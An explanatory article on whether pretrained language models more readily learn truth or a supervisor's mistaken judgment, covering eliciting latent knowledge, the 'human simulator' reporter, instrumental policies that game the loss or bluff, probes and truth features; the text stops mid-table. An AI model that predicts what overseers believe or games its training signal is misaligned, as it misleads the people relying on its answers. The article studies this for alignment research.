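# Is truth or the supervisor's judgment more salient in pretrained language models?

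## Two concepts that fit the same labels

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Developers usually build one in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the network's weights (billions of internal numbers) so that it predicts the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous collection of books, web pages and computer code. The resulting base model can continue almost any text plausibly but has not been trained to answer questions correctly. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a far smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. To build a model that judges statements, they use statements labelled "true" or "false" and adjust the weights to make the labelled answer more probable.

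The labels used in fine-tuning come from a supervisor, which may be a person, a team of paid annotators or a weaker model. They fit two concepts, whether a statement is true and what this supervisor would answer, which differ where the supervisor makes mistakes. Developers want the fine-tuned model to use truth, but a model that predicts the supervisor's answers does as well or slightly better in training, because the labels include those mistakes. Fine-tuning builds on what the network learned in pretraining, so which concept the model ends up using depends a good deal on which is easier to pick up from the base model.

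### Where the concepts part

Imagine a supervisor with a good general education who answers from memory.

| Question | True answer | Supervisor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is Paris the capital of France? | Yes | Yes |
| Is 12 divisible by 5? | No | No |
| Do whales breathe air? | Yes | Yes |
| Is 91 a prime number? | No | Yes |
| Can a person on the Moon see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye? | No | Yes |

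A model that answers the top three questions correctly could be using either concept. Only the questions about 91 (which is 7 times 13) and the Great Wall distinguish the two concepts, and a developer who shares the supervisor's misconceptions cannot tell which questions those are.

Training only on questions that people can answer reliably does not distinguish the two concepts either. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* considers an AI trained this way to answer questions about the world, such as why Alice has just wired $1,000 to someone's account. The AI can score well on the training set either by answering honestly or by predicting what a human would answer. The two strategies diverge later, on questions that no human could have answered alone.

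*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that runs the security equipment for a vault containing a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show. The developers add another component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, and they train it on scenes simple enough for people to label with confidence. One possible reporter, the "direct translator", converts the predictor's internal picture of the room into an answer. Another, the "human simulator", computes what a person watching the footage would conclude. Both answer yes while the diamond is safe. If a thief takes the diamond and rigs the camera so that the footage stays the same, the human simulator must still answer yes, while the direct translator switches to no (Alignment Research Center, *ELK prize results*).

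If the labels contain no mistakes, both reporters have the same loss (the quantity that training minimises), so the labels don't favour either one. Any mistake in the labels favours the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake. Christiano and colleagues construct this case as a possible failure and leave open which reporter training would produce.

When more than one feature fits the labels, ordinary networks tend to favor the easier one. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that when several features each predict the label, a network may enhance mainly the one that was easiest to decode before training. Sometimes the network favors an easier feature even though a harder one predicts the label better. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) adds that classifiers built on a trained network's representations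 become more biased towards the easier feature as both features become more predictive. Neither result involves a supervisor's opinions, but they give a reason to ask which concept is easier for a base model.

### Activations, probes and AUROC

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through several dozen layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) explains that a token's activations can depend on all earlier tokens but not on later ones. The activations at the end of a statement can therefore carry information about the whole statement.

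A linear probe is a classifier that predicts some property from a language model's activations. Without changing the language model, a researcher runs a few hundred statements through it, records the activations x at one layer, and fits weights w and a constant b so that the score w·x + b is high for true statements and low for false ones. If the score also sorts new statements correctly, the activations contain a truth feature, a pattern that varies with whether a statement is true. A supervisor feature is a pattern that varies with what the supervisor would answer, right or wrong.

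Replacing the truth labels with the supervisor's answers is not enough to find a supervisor feature. If the supervisor is right 95% of the time, a perfect truth probe matches 95% of the supervisor's answers, so a high score against those answers is weak evidence that a probe tracks the supervisor's judgment rather than truth. Only the statements the supervisor gets wrong can distinguish the two.

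Researchers often grade such scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case (here, a true statement) scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

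An AUROC below 0.5 means that the ranking is reversed. When Laubrock asked four commercial models whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI, the confidence ratings of the smallest, GPT-5.4-mini, had AUROCs between 0.20 and 0.34. A habit of answering "human" cannot produce this reversal, because it shifts every rating by the same amount without changing their order. Similarly, on statements that the supervisor gets wrong, a score that tracked the supervisor's answers perfectly would have an AUROC of zero for truth, because those answers are the opposite of the truth.

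### Ways to measure salience

The salience of a concept is how easily a prompt, a probe or a little fine-tuning picks it up from a model. Researchers use the word loosely and measure at least four different things.

The easiest test is a short prompt. A researcher asks a base model whether a statement is true, perhaps with a few solved examples, and checks the answers. To test the rival concept, the researcher describes the supervisor and asks for that person's answer. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) compared prompting with fine-tuning on seven language tasks, using base models from the GPT-4 family and correct labels. Prompts worked poorly at most model sizes. For the largest models, prompts with five examples came close to fine-tuning on many of the tasks, although Burns and colleagues suspect that prompting works better when similar tasks occur in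 the pretraining text.

Another measure is how accurate a probe becomes with few labels. Given many labels, a classifier may learn to detect both whether a sentence contains the word "dog" and whether "dog" is the subject of "run", but it will learn the first much sooner. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) measures this difference with minimum description length, the number of bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the model's representations. The paper computes it by training a classifier on successively larger blocks of data and adding up the bits needed to encode the labels in each new block. The total is smaller for features that the classifier learns quickly.

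A third approach finds the direction without labels. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which activations vary most across statements. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) apply it to the difference between a model's activations when "Yes" follows a claim and when "No" does. The leading component follows whichever property accounts for most of the variation in these differences, so it separates true claims from false ones if that property is truth. Variance doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so they choose the end that gives the higher AUROC.

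Finally, one can count how many labeled examples a model must be fine-tuned on before its answers to new questions follow the concept, or how many counterexamples it needs before it stops following a rival concept. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write positive text when a target feature was present in the prompt and negative text otherwise. A misleading feature usually appeared alongside the target. When the target was one of the easiest to extract, the model learned to ignore the misleading feature without any counterexamples. For three progressively harder targets, counterexamples had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training data.

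These measures can disagree about the same concept in the same model. Laubrock tested six base models on statements with and without negation. Probes predicted truth at or near ceiling accuracy in all six, but several models' answers did not depend on whether the statements were true. Truth in those models was highly salient when measured by probing but barely salient when measured by prompting. Burns and colleagues found that, with correct labels, linear probes on the last layer averaged 72% accuracy, while fine-tuning reached 82%. When they fine-tuned on a weaker model's faulty labels before fitting the probe to correct ones, the probe reached 78%. So even a little training on bad labels can change how salient the truth is to a probe.

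A probe may predict the effects of fine-tuning better than prompting does. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) took relations that models had learned in pretraining, such as place to continent, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary animal. "Europe" became "crab", so the new answer for Paris was "crab". They fine-tuned models on some of the places and tested whether the models also answered "crab" for Munich, which they had left out of the training. Across 70 relations and within each of eleven models, success correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with how well a linear probe could predict the original answers before fine-tuning. The correlation with how well a prompted model could recall those answers was 0.63 to 0.74. However, these relations are facts about places and companies, and nobody has shown that probes also predict better than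 prompting when truth is set against a supervisor's opinion.

Burns and colleagues list "What is a good definition of 'salience'?" as an open question. Without an agreed definition, anyone who claims that truth is more salient than the supervisor's judgment needs to specify how they measured salience.

### Prior odds against evidence from labels

Which concept a model learns depends on the labels as well as on salience, because every label is evidence about which concept produced it. An idealised example with invented numbers shows how the two trade off. The two concepts are rival hypotheses about where the labels come from, and the prior odds represent salience, starting at 1000 to 1 in favour of truth. The labels match the truth 95% of the time and match a good model of the supervisor 99% of the time, since that model also predicts most of the supervisor's mistakes. Under each hypothesis,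 the noise rate is the one that fits the labels, 5% for truth and 1% for the supervisor model.

If a hypothesis gives each of its predictions probability p and matches a share p of the labels, its average log-probability per label is p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). This is about −0.199 for truth and −0.056 for the supervisor model, so each label shifts the log-odds towards the supervisor model by about 0.14 nats on average (nats are units of evidence measured with natural logarithms). Initial odds of 1000 to 1 in favour of truth equal ln 1000, or 6.9 nats, which about 49 labels cancel. After 100 labels, the odds favour the supervisor model by roughly 1500 to 1.

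The odds change mostly because of the few labels on which the truth and the supervisor differ. A label that both hypotheses predict multiplies the odds in favor of the supervisor model by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. A label that only the supervisor model predicts multiplies them by 0.99/0.05, or nearly 20, while one that only truth predicts divides them by 95. The figure of 49 is therefore an average, and the number of labels needed in a particular case could be smaller or much larger.

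Changing the invented numbers changes the picture unevenly.

| Prior odds for truth | Labels that match the truth | Labels that match the supervisor model | Nats gained per label | Labels needed to reach even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 to 1 | 95% | 99% | 0.143 | 49 |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 95% | 99% | 0.143 | 97 |
| 1000 to 1 | 99% | 99.8% | 0.042 | 167 |
| 1000 to 1 | 95% | 96% | 0.031 | 226 |
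| 1000 to 1 | 95% | 95% | 0 | never |

Raising the prior odds on truth a thousandfold keeps it favored for only 48 more labels, because that number grows with the logarithm of the odds. Making the mistakes harder to predict has a much larger effect. In the bottom row, the errors are random slips that no feature of the question predicts, so the best model of the supervisor predicts the labels no better than truth does, and no number of labels shifts the odds. Real supervisors' errors are seldom this random, because people share misconceptions and a weaker model fails on particular kinds of question. Burns and colleagues say the errors in their weak labels depend on the individual example and are much harder to deal with than uniform noise.

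Fine-tuning is not literally Bayesian. The network stores no odds, gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, and the result can be a mixture that follows the truth on arithmetic and the supervisor on history. The example shows how salience, the number of labels and the predictability of errors trade off, but it cannot predict how many labels a real model needs. It agrees with Burns and colleagues, who expect that plain fitting to unlimited labels from a supervisor should end in perfect imitation, though actual training uses limited data and stops after a few passes.

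Experiments by Lovering and colleagues support part of the trade-off. They found that the more extractable a feature is after pretraining, the less evidence a model needs to adopt it during fine-tuning. They also trained a small network without pretraining on an artificial task with number sequences. When the correct feature was as easy to detect as the misleading one, counterexamples in 0.1% of the data were enough for the network to learn the correct feature. When the correct feature was far harder to detect, the network failed even with a large share of counterexamples. The misleading features were surface cues, such as a particular symbol or the length of a sentence, which are much simpler to learn than another person's beliefs.

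## Why pretraining might favour truth, and why it might favour the supervisor

Truth and a person's beliefs are far more abstract than a symbol or the length of a sentence. Researchers have argued about which of the two a base model learns more readily, based on what a network needs to predict text. Their arguments support both answers, and the best-known argument for truth is also an argument for the supervisor's judgment.

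### Truth as a natural abstraction

Neural networks that learn only to predict often end up with concepts that people also use. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), calls such concepts natural abstractions. His example in *Alignment By Default* (2020) is the concept of a tree. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain everything there is to know about trees, but no simple part of it would correspond to "tree". In some networks trained without labels, however, a single neuron, or one direction in the activations of a few neurons, responds to trees.

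Wentworth argues that most details have no predictable effect at a distance. The position of one molecule in a tree's bark slightly affects distant things, but noise hides the effect. A good summary of the tree keeps only what still matters far away, and the abstraction is natural if roughly the same summary works however one defines "far away". A network cannot track every molecule, so it needs such summaries to predict distant things, and different networks should arrive at similar ones.

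Wentworth is interested in human values, which he treats as a property of people, much as a branching pattern is a property of trees. He gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction will represent human values in some simple way. If a similar argument holds for truth, then truth would be salient, because later training could use a representation that already exists.

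*Natural Abstractions* (Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, 2023) divides the natural abstraction hypothesis into two parts. The first is that many learning systems, including people and neural networks, arrive at similar concepts from a roughly discrete set. The second describes those concepts mathematically, as functions of information that is repeated across many parts of a system. For example, the rotation speed of a gear qualifies because you can work it out from any small patch of the turning gear. The velocity of a single atom doesn't qualify, because you can't work it out from distant patches.

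Chan and colleagues give a formal proof of Wentworth's telephone theorem. It concerns a chain of variables X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, in which each depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. The mutual information between X₁ and Xₙ, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, never rises as n grows and cannot fall below zero, so it approaches a limit. The theorem shows that a summary carrying the surviving information also converges.

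Chan and colleagues think that intuition and examples support many of the hypothesis's claims, but they warn that the theorems add little evidence. No theorem they reviewed implies that different systems learn the same concepts. The telephone theorem describes what happens at infinite distance, while most useful concepts matter at moderate distances. For example, a gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. The definitions also depend on how one divides a system into variables. If two particles always lie on the same side of a point, their positions share information, but the pair's centre of mass and separation may share none.

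Their objection about encoding bears most directly on salience. The theorems concern how much information a system carries, not how hard it is to extract. A well-encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but nobody can read it without the key. Similarly, a base model's activations could contain everything needed to settle whether a statement is true, but in a form that no linear probe, prompt or small set of labels would reveal.

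### Whether the hypothesis covers truth

Truth is an odd candidate for a natural abstraction because it is a relation between a statement and what it describes, whereas something like a tree is a physical object that affects its surroundings. "Whales breathe air" and "12 is divisible by 3" are both true, but whales and the number 12 share no physical feature that makes the statements true. Chan and colleagues note that the theory deals with physical abstractions and does not directly cover mathematical ones. But they suggest that a mathematical concept may become a natural abstraction if it appears often enough in the world, as the Fibonacci sequence does in nature.

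Truth might be relevant "far away" in this sense, if distance is measured in words, because whether a statement is true affects what comes much later in a text. A traveller with the wrong departure time misses the train, a witness contradicts a false alibi, and someone corrects a wrong step in a proof. A feature marking which statements fit the rest of the described world would help to predict all of these. This argument is informal and does not follow from the theorems. Truth also satisfies logical constraints that few other features satisfy, which is why some researchers hope to find it without labels.

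The same reasoning suggests that the supervisor's judgment could be salient too. Wentworth thinks "human" is a natural abstraction just as "tree" is, and a person's beliefs are as much a property of that person as their values. What a well-educated adult would say about the Great Wall of China affects a lot of text, while the private misconceptions of one annotator affect almost none. If the hypothesis holds, a base model should have convenient features for the judgments of familiar types of people. Truth should be more salient relative to the judgments of an unfamiliar supervisor, such as a small language model with peculiar errors.

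### The missing cookies

A more direct argument for truth is that predicting people requires modelling the world separately from their beliefs. A participant in an online discussion about finding truth features illustrated this with a short story. A mother bakes cookies, and her children all say they want to eat the cookies in the kitchen, not knowing that their father has already eaten every cookie. The reader has to guess what happens when the children go into the kitchen.

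Every child believes the cookies are there, but a competent model predicts that they find none and then change their minds. A model that predicted events from the children's opinions would have them start eating. When the participant tried the story on GPT-4, the children found no cookies. That is only one prompt, and GPT-4 had received further training after pretraining.

The participant argued that it is simpler for a network to maintain one model of reality, and record everything else as small deviations from it, than to learn a separate set of facts for every speaker, story and story within a story. Even in a fantasy novel, water is wet and fire burns. A network organised like this would use its model of reality for almost all text, but its model of a particular person's mistakes only when someone similar was speaking. That would be a good reason for truth to be the more salient concept.

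However, a network can predict the empty kitchen in this example without having any feature that marks "There are cookies in the kitchen" as false. Fine-tuning on true/false labels needs a comparison between the statement and the network's model of the situation, and that comparison might not exist in a convenient form. Another participant suggested that it might, because a network that can detect a character's false claims can better predict the character's later ones.

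### Intended and instrumental policies

Paul Christiano has set out the main case that pretraining might favour the supervisor. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), he contrasts the intended policy, which is to answer honestly, with an instrumental policy of giving whatever answers achieve a low loss. If people supply the labels, the instrumental policy is to predict what they would say.

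Replacing the labels with another training signal does not remove the problem. A model that has learned to do well by that signal will answer badly wherever people cannot tell good answers from bad ones. This does not require a hidden plan, because the model may simply have learned to game the loss. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives a comic example in which a person asks for an important superintelligent insight. The model works out what this person is most likely to believe and replies that all problems are the fault of the person's "outgroup".

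Christiano gives two reasons why training might produce the instrumental policy. First, predictable errors in the labels give that policy an advantage, as in the earlier worked example. Second, an AI may already have machinery for predicting people because its main task requires it. The AI can reuse that machinery to predict the supervisor, whereas honest answers may require new machinery to translate its internal model of the world into natural language.

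Christiano has illustrated the difference with invented numbers. Suppose a model of the world takes a trillion bits to specify and both policies use it. Beyond that, the instrumental policy needs perhaps 1,000 bits to pick out the part that predicts what people put into the training set, and the intended policy needs perhaps 10,000 for the rules of translation. If every extra bit halves a policy's prior probability, the instrumental policy's prior is 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ (roughly 10²⁷⁰⁹) times higher. A gap anywhere near this size would make honest answers very hard to learn, even though gradient descent does not literally count bits.

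The gap may be much smaller for a language model. Pretraining has already taught it to connect its internal representations with words, so it may not need to learn the translation from scratch. But predicting a supervisor's answers is also close to what it did throughout pretraining, as Christiano noted in a 2021 comment. In the same exchange, he said he was unsure whether honest answering or human prediction was easier to learn, though he expected honest answering to lose eventually.

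People wrote most of the training text, which adds to the case for the supervisor. Pretraining rewards a network for predicting what the writer put next, so if the writer believes that 91 is prime, the network does better by predicting the mistake. Truth helps only to the extent that it helps predict the text. Human supervisors also resemble the people who wrote the corpus. This is one reason Burns and colleagues worry that human errors may be easier for strong models to imitate than the errors of the small models in their experiments.

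### An average of human opinion

One participant in the cookie discussion took this argument further, claiming that a base model contains only simulations of the processes that produce human text, such as single authors, teams of editors, wiki contributors and fictional characters. The nearest thing to truth in such a model would be an average of what all humans think about a question. The participant expected the network to compute this average by about the middle layers and then adjust it for the biases of the speaker being simulated.

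The cookie story rules out one version of this view. Averaging the children's opinions wrongly puts the cookies in the kitchen, while averaging the opinions of the story's author and readers gives the right answer, because they all know what the father did. A good predictor therefore needs more than the beliefs of the people in a text. The beliefs of the people who wrote it might still be enough, and a supervisor who writes labels is in the author's position.

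The defender of truth replied that a network relying on authors' opinions would have to learn afresh what the average storyteller believes for each kind of story, which is harder than keeping one model of reality. The other participant conceded that "averaged" was the wrong word, and that a large enough model could discover a fact no human had discovered if the training text contained enough evidence for it and it helped prediction. They still doubted that a network would store such facts in an easily recognisable way, separate from common beliefs such as vampire lore.

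How well the training text separates truth from opinion depends on the subject. People may often mistake 91 for a prime, but text collected from the web also includes the output of programs that list the primes correctly. To predict both the opinions and the output, a network needs the arithmetic as well as the misconception. By contrast, most text about whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon consists of people's assertions. A network can still get the answer right by giving more weight to astronauts and careful writers, or by working out how small the wall would look. But a feature for "what careful writers say" would agree with truth on almost every such question in the corpus, so a researcher would struggle to tell the two apart.

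### Labels that are good enough and bad enough

Even if truth is salient in the base model, fine-tuning may teach the model to predict the labelling process rather than the truth. Wentworth raises this worry about human values in *Alignment By Default*. Data about what people want has to be collected somehow, such as by asking them to rate outcomes, and the collection process is only a proxy for their values. A model that predicts this process exactly will fit the data better than one that uses the values themselves.

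Wentworth hopes the data are too noisy for the model to discover how the collection process departs from human values. If a simple representation of human values already exists after pretraining, the model can score well by using it and may never learn the details of how the data were collected. This requires data good enough for the model to identify human values as the relevant concept, but too noisy for it to learn where the collection process departs from them. Wentworth calls this range of data quality a window and says it may not exist.

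The same window applies to truth. In the worked example, truth kept its lead for about 49 labels. By then, the labels must also have ruled out other features that happen to fit, such as whether a statement sounds confident. If that takes 30 labels, the window runs from 30 to 49, but if it takes 60, there is no window. If the errors were purely random, the window would stay open.

Wentworth expects most training objectives to miss the window, because even a little data would be enough to distinguish the proxy from human values. Developers might find better objectives by trial and error, keeping the systems that seem to do what people want, but this selects for systems that look right to the developers, which brings back the original problem. He gives the approach a 10–20% chance of working if the base model represents human values simply. He puts the chance of that condition at 70%, so the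 combined chance is 7–14%, in line with his overall estimate of about 10%. These figures can't be applied to truth, because human values are harder to define than the truth of a statement.

### A test with French sentences

Christiano suggested a way to replace some of this argument with evidence. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021), he imagines a model such as GPT-3 that has learned to predict both English and French but has seen few translations. Overseers who read only English want it to answer questions in English about French sentences. They can check its answers about grammar against a textbook and its answers about word meanings against a dictionary, but they cannot check its answers about whether the writer sounds angry or sad.

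The overseers fine-tune the model on grammar and definitions. Bilingual speakers then judge its answers about tone. The model must already know something about tone, because tone helps it predict the next word in a French text, so the experiment tests whether it will report what it knows. Some kinds of question are harder than others, so Christiano recommends comparing a model trained on one kind of question with a model that wasn't, using questions of that kind for both.

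He doubted that training on two categories would be enough, and suggested also training the model to give plausible answers about tone. If an overseer asks whether a writer is angry or sad, citing a word in the sentence as a sign of sadness is the right kind of answer, even if the overseer cannot check it, while "*en colère* means 'angry'" is plainly the wrong kind.

| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
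|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the knowledge to predict text | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Gives plausible answers | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Gives accurate answers | Trained | Trained | Tested only |

Christiano hoped that training models to give plausible answers would leave only models that answer truthfully about tone and models that bluff convincingly. Since the model must answer truthfully about grammar and definitions, doing the same for tone might be the easiest thing to learn. Overseers could make bluffing harder by asking about the same French construction in several contexts and penalising inconsistent answers.

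A good result would be only limited evidence about truth in general. Christiano points out that honest answers about French sentences closely resemble pretraining text, while convincing bluffs do not. Honesty's advantage could disappear on questions that no human can answer. He suggests repeating the test with a system that plays Go or StarCraft and answers questions about the game, ideally with no human commentary on the game in its training data.

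Wrong answers about tone would be ambiguous too, because they could come from ignorance as well as from predicting the overseer. Christiano expected systems like GPT-3 to fail for mundane reasons before they learned the instrumental policy. Sentences with misleading words would separate the two explanations better. For example, *déception* means "disappointment", but an overseer who doesn't know French would probably take it for "deception". A model that follows the overseer's judgment should make the same mistake, even if it predicts French text well.

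Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) also studied whether training for honesty carries over to new situations. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, they tested ways to make models honest in a range of settings where they lie. The most successful methods included prompts that encourage honesty and fine-tuning on general examples that discourage deception. But lying differs from adopting a supervisor's misconceptions, so these results do not settle which concept a base model picks up from faulty labels.

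Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result in the French test at about 50%. In the comments, one reader gave rough estimates of more than 80% for a negative result and less than 1% for success through plausibility training alone. The reader argued that plausibility checks leave a range of models, from completely honest ones to coherent ones that are often wrong. Christiano replied that a model cannot stay coherent under close questioning unless it understands what the words mean to people, which narrows the range considerably. The reader still expected honesty to carry over better in translation than elsewhere, but not completely. Christiano said this was not clear to him and that an experiment could check it.

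## How a truth feature forms during pretraining

Probing experiments find a convenient truth feature in base models, though none of these arguments establishes that there is one. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark collected short, uncontroversial statements, such as claims about which country a city is in, and recorded the activations they produced in Meta's Llama models of several sizes. In the larger models, the activations for true and false statements formed two separate groups. The difference between the groups' averages gave a direction that also separated true from false statements on other topics.

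Pretraining text has no labels marking statements as true, so it's not obvious why a network that only predicts text would develop a truth direction. Researchers have proposed two related explanations, one based on which statements appear together and the other on who makes them.

### Truth as a clue to the next statement

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. For example, a page that claims the moon landing was a hoax is more likely to go on to claim that the Earth is flat. A network that represents the first claim as false can therefore better predict the next one.

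Their evidence from real text is thin. It comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators labelled events by whether the article presented them as having happened. About 2.1% of the events with definite labels were labelled false. Two events from the same article were both labelled false 0.09% of the time, about twice the rate expected if false labels were scattered at random. But these clusters are not necessarily misinformation, because when an article accurately reports that a strike did not take place, the strike is labelled false.

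To study the idea in isolation, Ravfogel and colleagues generated four-token sequences such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". Each subject has one correct attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes in a sequence are correct, and otherwise both are random. The sequences have no style or tone, so a network can recognise a false sequence only by comparing its first attribute with the correct one.

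Suppose ρ is 0.5 and a network has memorised every correct attribute. If it ignores the first pair, its best prediction for the last token gives about half the probability to the correct attribute and spreads the rest over all the attributes. In a true sequence, the correct attribute gets a probability of about 0.5 when it should get 1. In a false sequence, almost every attribute gets half the probability it should. In both cases, the network loses one bit that it could save by checking whether the first pair is correct.

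With many possible attributes, the average saving is the binary entropy of ρ, −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ). This is 1 bit when ρ is 0.5 and 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99, so tracking truth helps most when true and false sequences are equally common, but still helps a little when false ones are rare.

### How one layer can check a fact

The simplest network that Ravfogel and colleagues studied has a single attention layer, which combines information from the tokens so far, followed by a normalisation step that rescales the activations to a fixed length. During training, the network learns each fact in both directions. The token "France" adds a component for Paris and subtracts one for France, and "Paris" does the reverse.

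These components cancel after "France, Paris" but not after "France, Rome", because "Rome" adds Italy and subtracts Rome, leaving Paris − France + Italy − Rome. If every component has size 1, the squared length of what remains is 0 for the true pair and 4 for the false one.

Normalisation rescales the activations to a fixed length, which makes the next prediction more confident after a true pair than after a false one. After a true pair, the activations contain little besides the next prediction, so rescaling strengthens it. After a false pair, the leftover components take up part of the fixed length and weaken the prediction. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in this network, a linear probe on the first attribute can separate true from false sequences after normalisation but not before.

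When a similar network learned all of its weights, training had two phases. With 512 subjects and ρ at 0.99, the network memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of 128 sequences, but still predicted the correct attribute with near certainty after a false pair. A truth feature appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, and the network became less confident after false pairs at around the same time. The feature took longer to appear when false sequences were rarer, and it never appeared when there were none.

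Small transformers trained on English sentences about real people and places showed the same two phases. However, each model learned only one relation, such as where people work, so the experiment doesn't explain why a single direction would work across topics.

### Signs of the same process in pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B on sentences about the languages people speak. The model gave the correct last word about 4.5 times more probability after true sentences than after false ones. A linear classifier separated true from false sentences with more than 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. Shifting the activations in the "true" direction tended to make the correct word more probable, even after false sentences, so the direction affects what the model writes.

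They then examined checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) of Pythia-6.9B, an openly released base model. The probe in this test predicts whether the preceding text is true.

| Training step | Facts recalled | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.383 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.587 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.754 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.802 |
| 100,000 | 83.5% | 0.818 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 |

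Recall rises faster at first, but the two phases overlap. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest they overlap because a real model keeps encountering new facts throughout training. They found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the feature develops gradually across many layers. Real models may therefore learn to track truth for the same reason as the small network but compute it differently.

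### Grouping truthful speakers

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando et al., 2024) proposes that a language model groups reliable sources into a truthful persona and infers from the context whether that persona is speaking. The sources are the people and organisations that produce text. None of them is right about everything, so the model cannot learn truth by copying one of them. But reliable sources may have things in common, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, which the model could use to group them.

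Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, a Llama model fine-tuned to follow instructions, rather than on a base model. They used questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Linear probes were used to predict whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful from its activations at the end of the question, before it began to answer. The best probe reached an F1 score of about 65%, better than guessing but not reliable (F1 combines how many of a classifier's positive predictions are right with how many positive cases it finds). Since the probe had no access to the answer, Joshi and colleagues think it probably detected the question's style or a false assumption in it.

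Their fine-tuning results are stronger. Training Alpaca on true answers raised its share of truthful answers from 39% to 74% on 164 new questions about unrelated facts, and training it on false answers lowered the share to 10%. A quarter of the training examples worked as well as the full set, which suggests that Alpaca was drawing on something it had already learned. Training on the same number of ordinary trivia or web-search questions did not help, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the improvement.

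The improvement carried over less well to a different set of 83 questions about misconceptions. Training on true answers raised truthfulness from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, although training on false answers cut it to 31%. Joshi and colleagues note that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so some of the larger gain there may come from learning to reject the question's assumption. Each experiment also used only true answers or only false ones for training. Training on answers from a supervisor who is usually right but makes particular mistakes would have tested the question here more directly.

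### Agents that do arithmetic

To control the source of the errors, Joshi and colleagues trained a small transformer on equations written by invented agents. Each operator had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and they randomly chose one to be "true". In one version of the data, two agents mostly used the true meanings and two mostly used the false ones. In the other, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators.

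Probes better predicted whether the network would give a true answer in the version with consistent groups, even for operators left out of the probe's training. Without such groups, the results varied more. In a related experiment, the training data never showed certain agents using one of the operators. When the other agents formed groups, the network correctly extended a truthful agent's behaviour to the missing operator. Without groups, it gave false answers for the most truthful agent, because the most similar agent was wrong about that operator.

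Just before the network answered, probes recovered the true answer with 92–100% accuracy and the false one with 79–96%, whether or not the agent was truthful. Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation reached at most 48%. The network apparently computes both answers and then outputs the one that fits the agent. If base models treat common misconceptions the same way, fine-tuning on a supervisor's labels would only have to change which of the computed answers the model outputs. Learning to output the supervisor's answer could then be as easy as learning to output the true one.

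### When the errors are consistent

Neither explanation gives a network a way to recognise an error that most of its sources share. Ravfogel and colleagues treat the attribute that appears most often with a subject as the correct one, and false attributes as random. If most texts said that the Great Wall was visible from the Moon, the network would memorise this as a fact, and its truth feature would mark it as true.

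In the persona account, the network can associate an error with unreliable sources if only they repeat it, but if otherwise careful writers repeat it, the error becomes part of what the truthful persona would say. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text that agrees with the facts most experts in a field accept. In their arithmetic data, the false meanings of the operators are as consistent as the true ones, and nothing in the equations marks either as correct.

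In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) compared random and consistent errors by training transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one dataset, while in the other, one false rule produced every wrong solution to a given type of problem.

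A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution half the probability. Krestnikov compared the correct solution with all possible errors combined. Comparing it with a single error would exaggerate any preference for truth, because a model that cannot predict a random error spreads probability over many possible ones. In a model with 86 million parameters (adjustable weights), the correct solution received 59.0% of the probability against random errors and 48.8% against consistent ones. The second figure was below 50% because the consistent errors were slightly shorter. Smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution even when the errors were random.

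Larger models gave similar results. For these models, Krestnikov added a dataset in which a digit in the problem determined which of about ten wrong answers appeared. These errors varied from problem to problem, but a model could learn to predict them.

| Errors in the training data | 418M parameters | 1.12B parameters | 3.08B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
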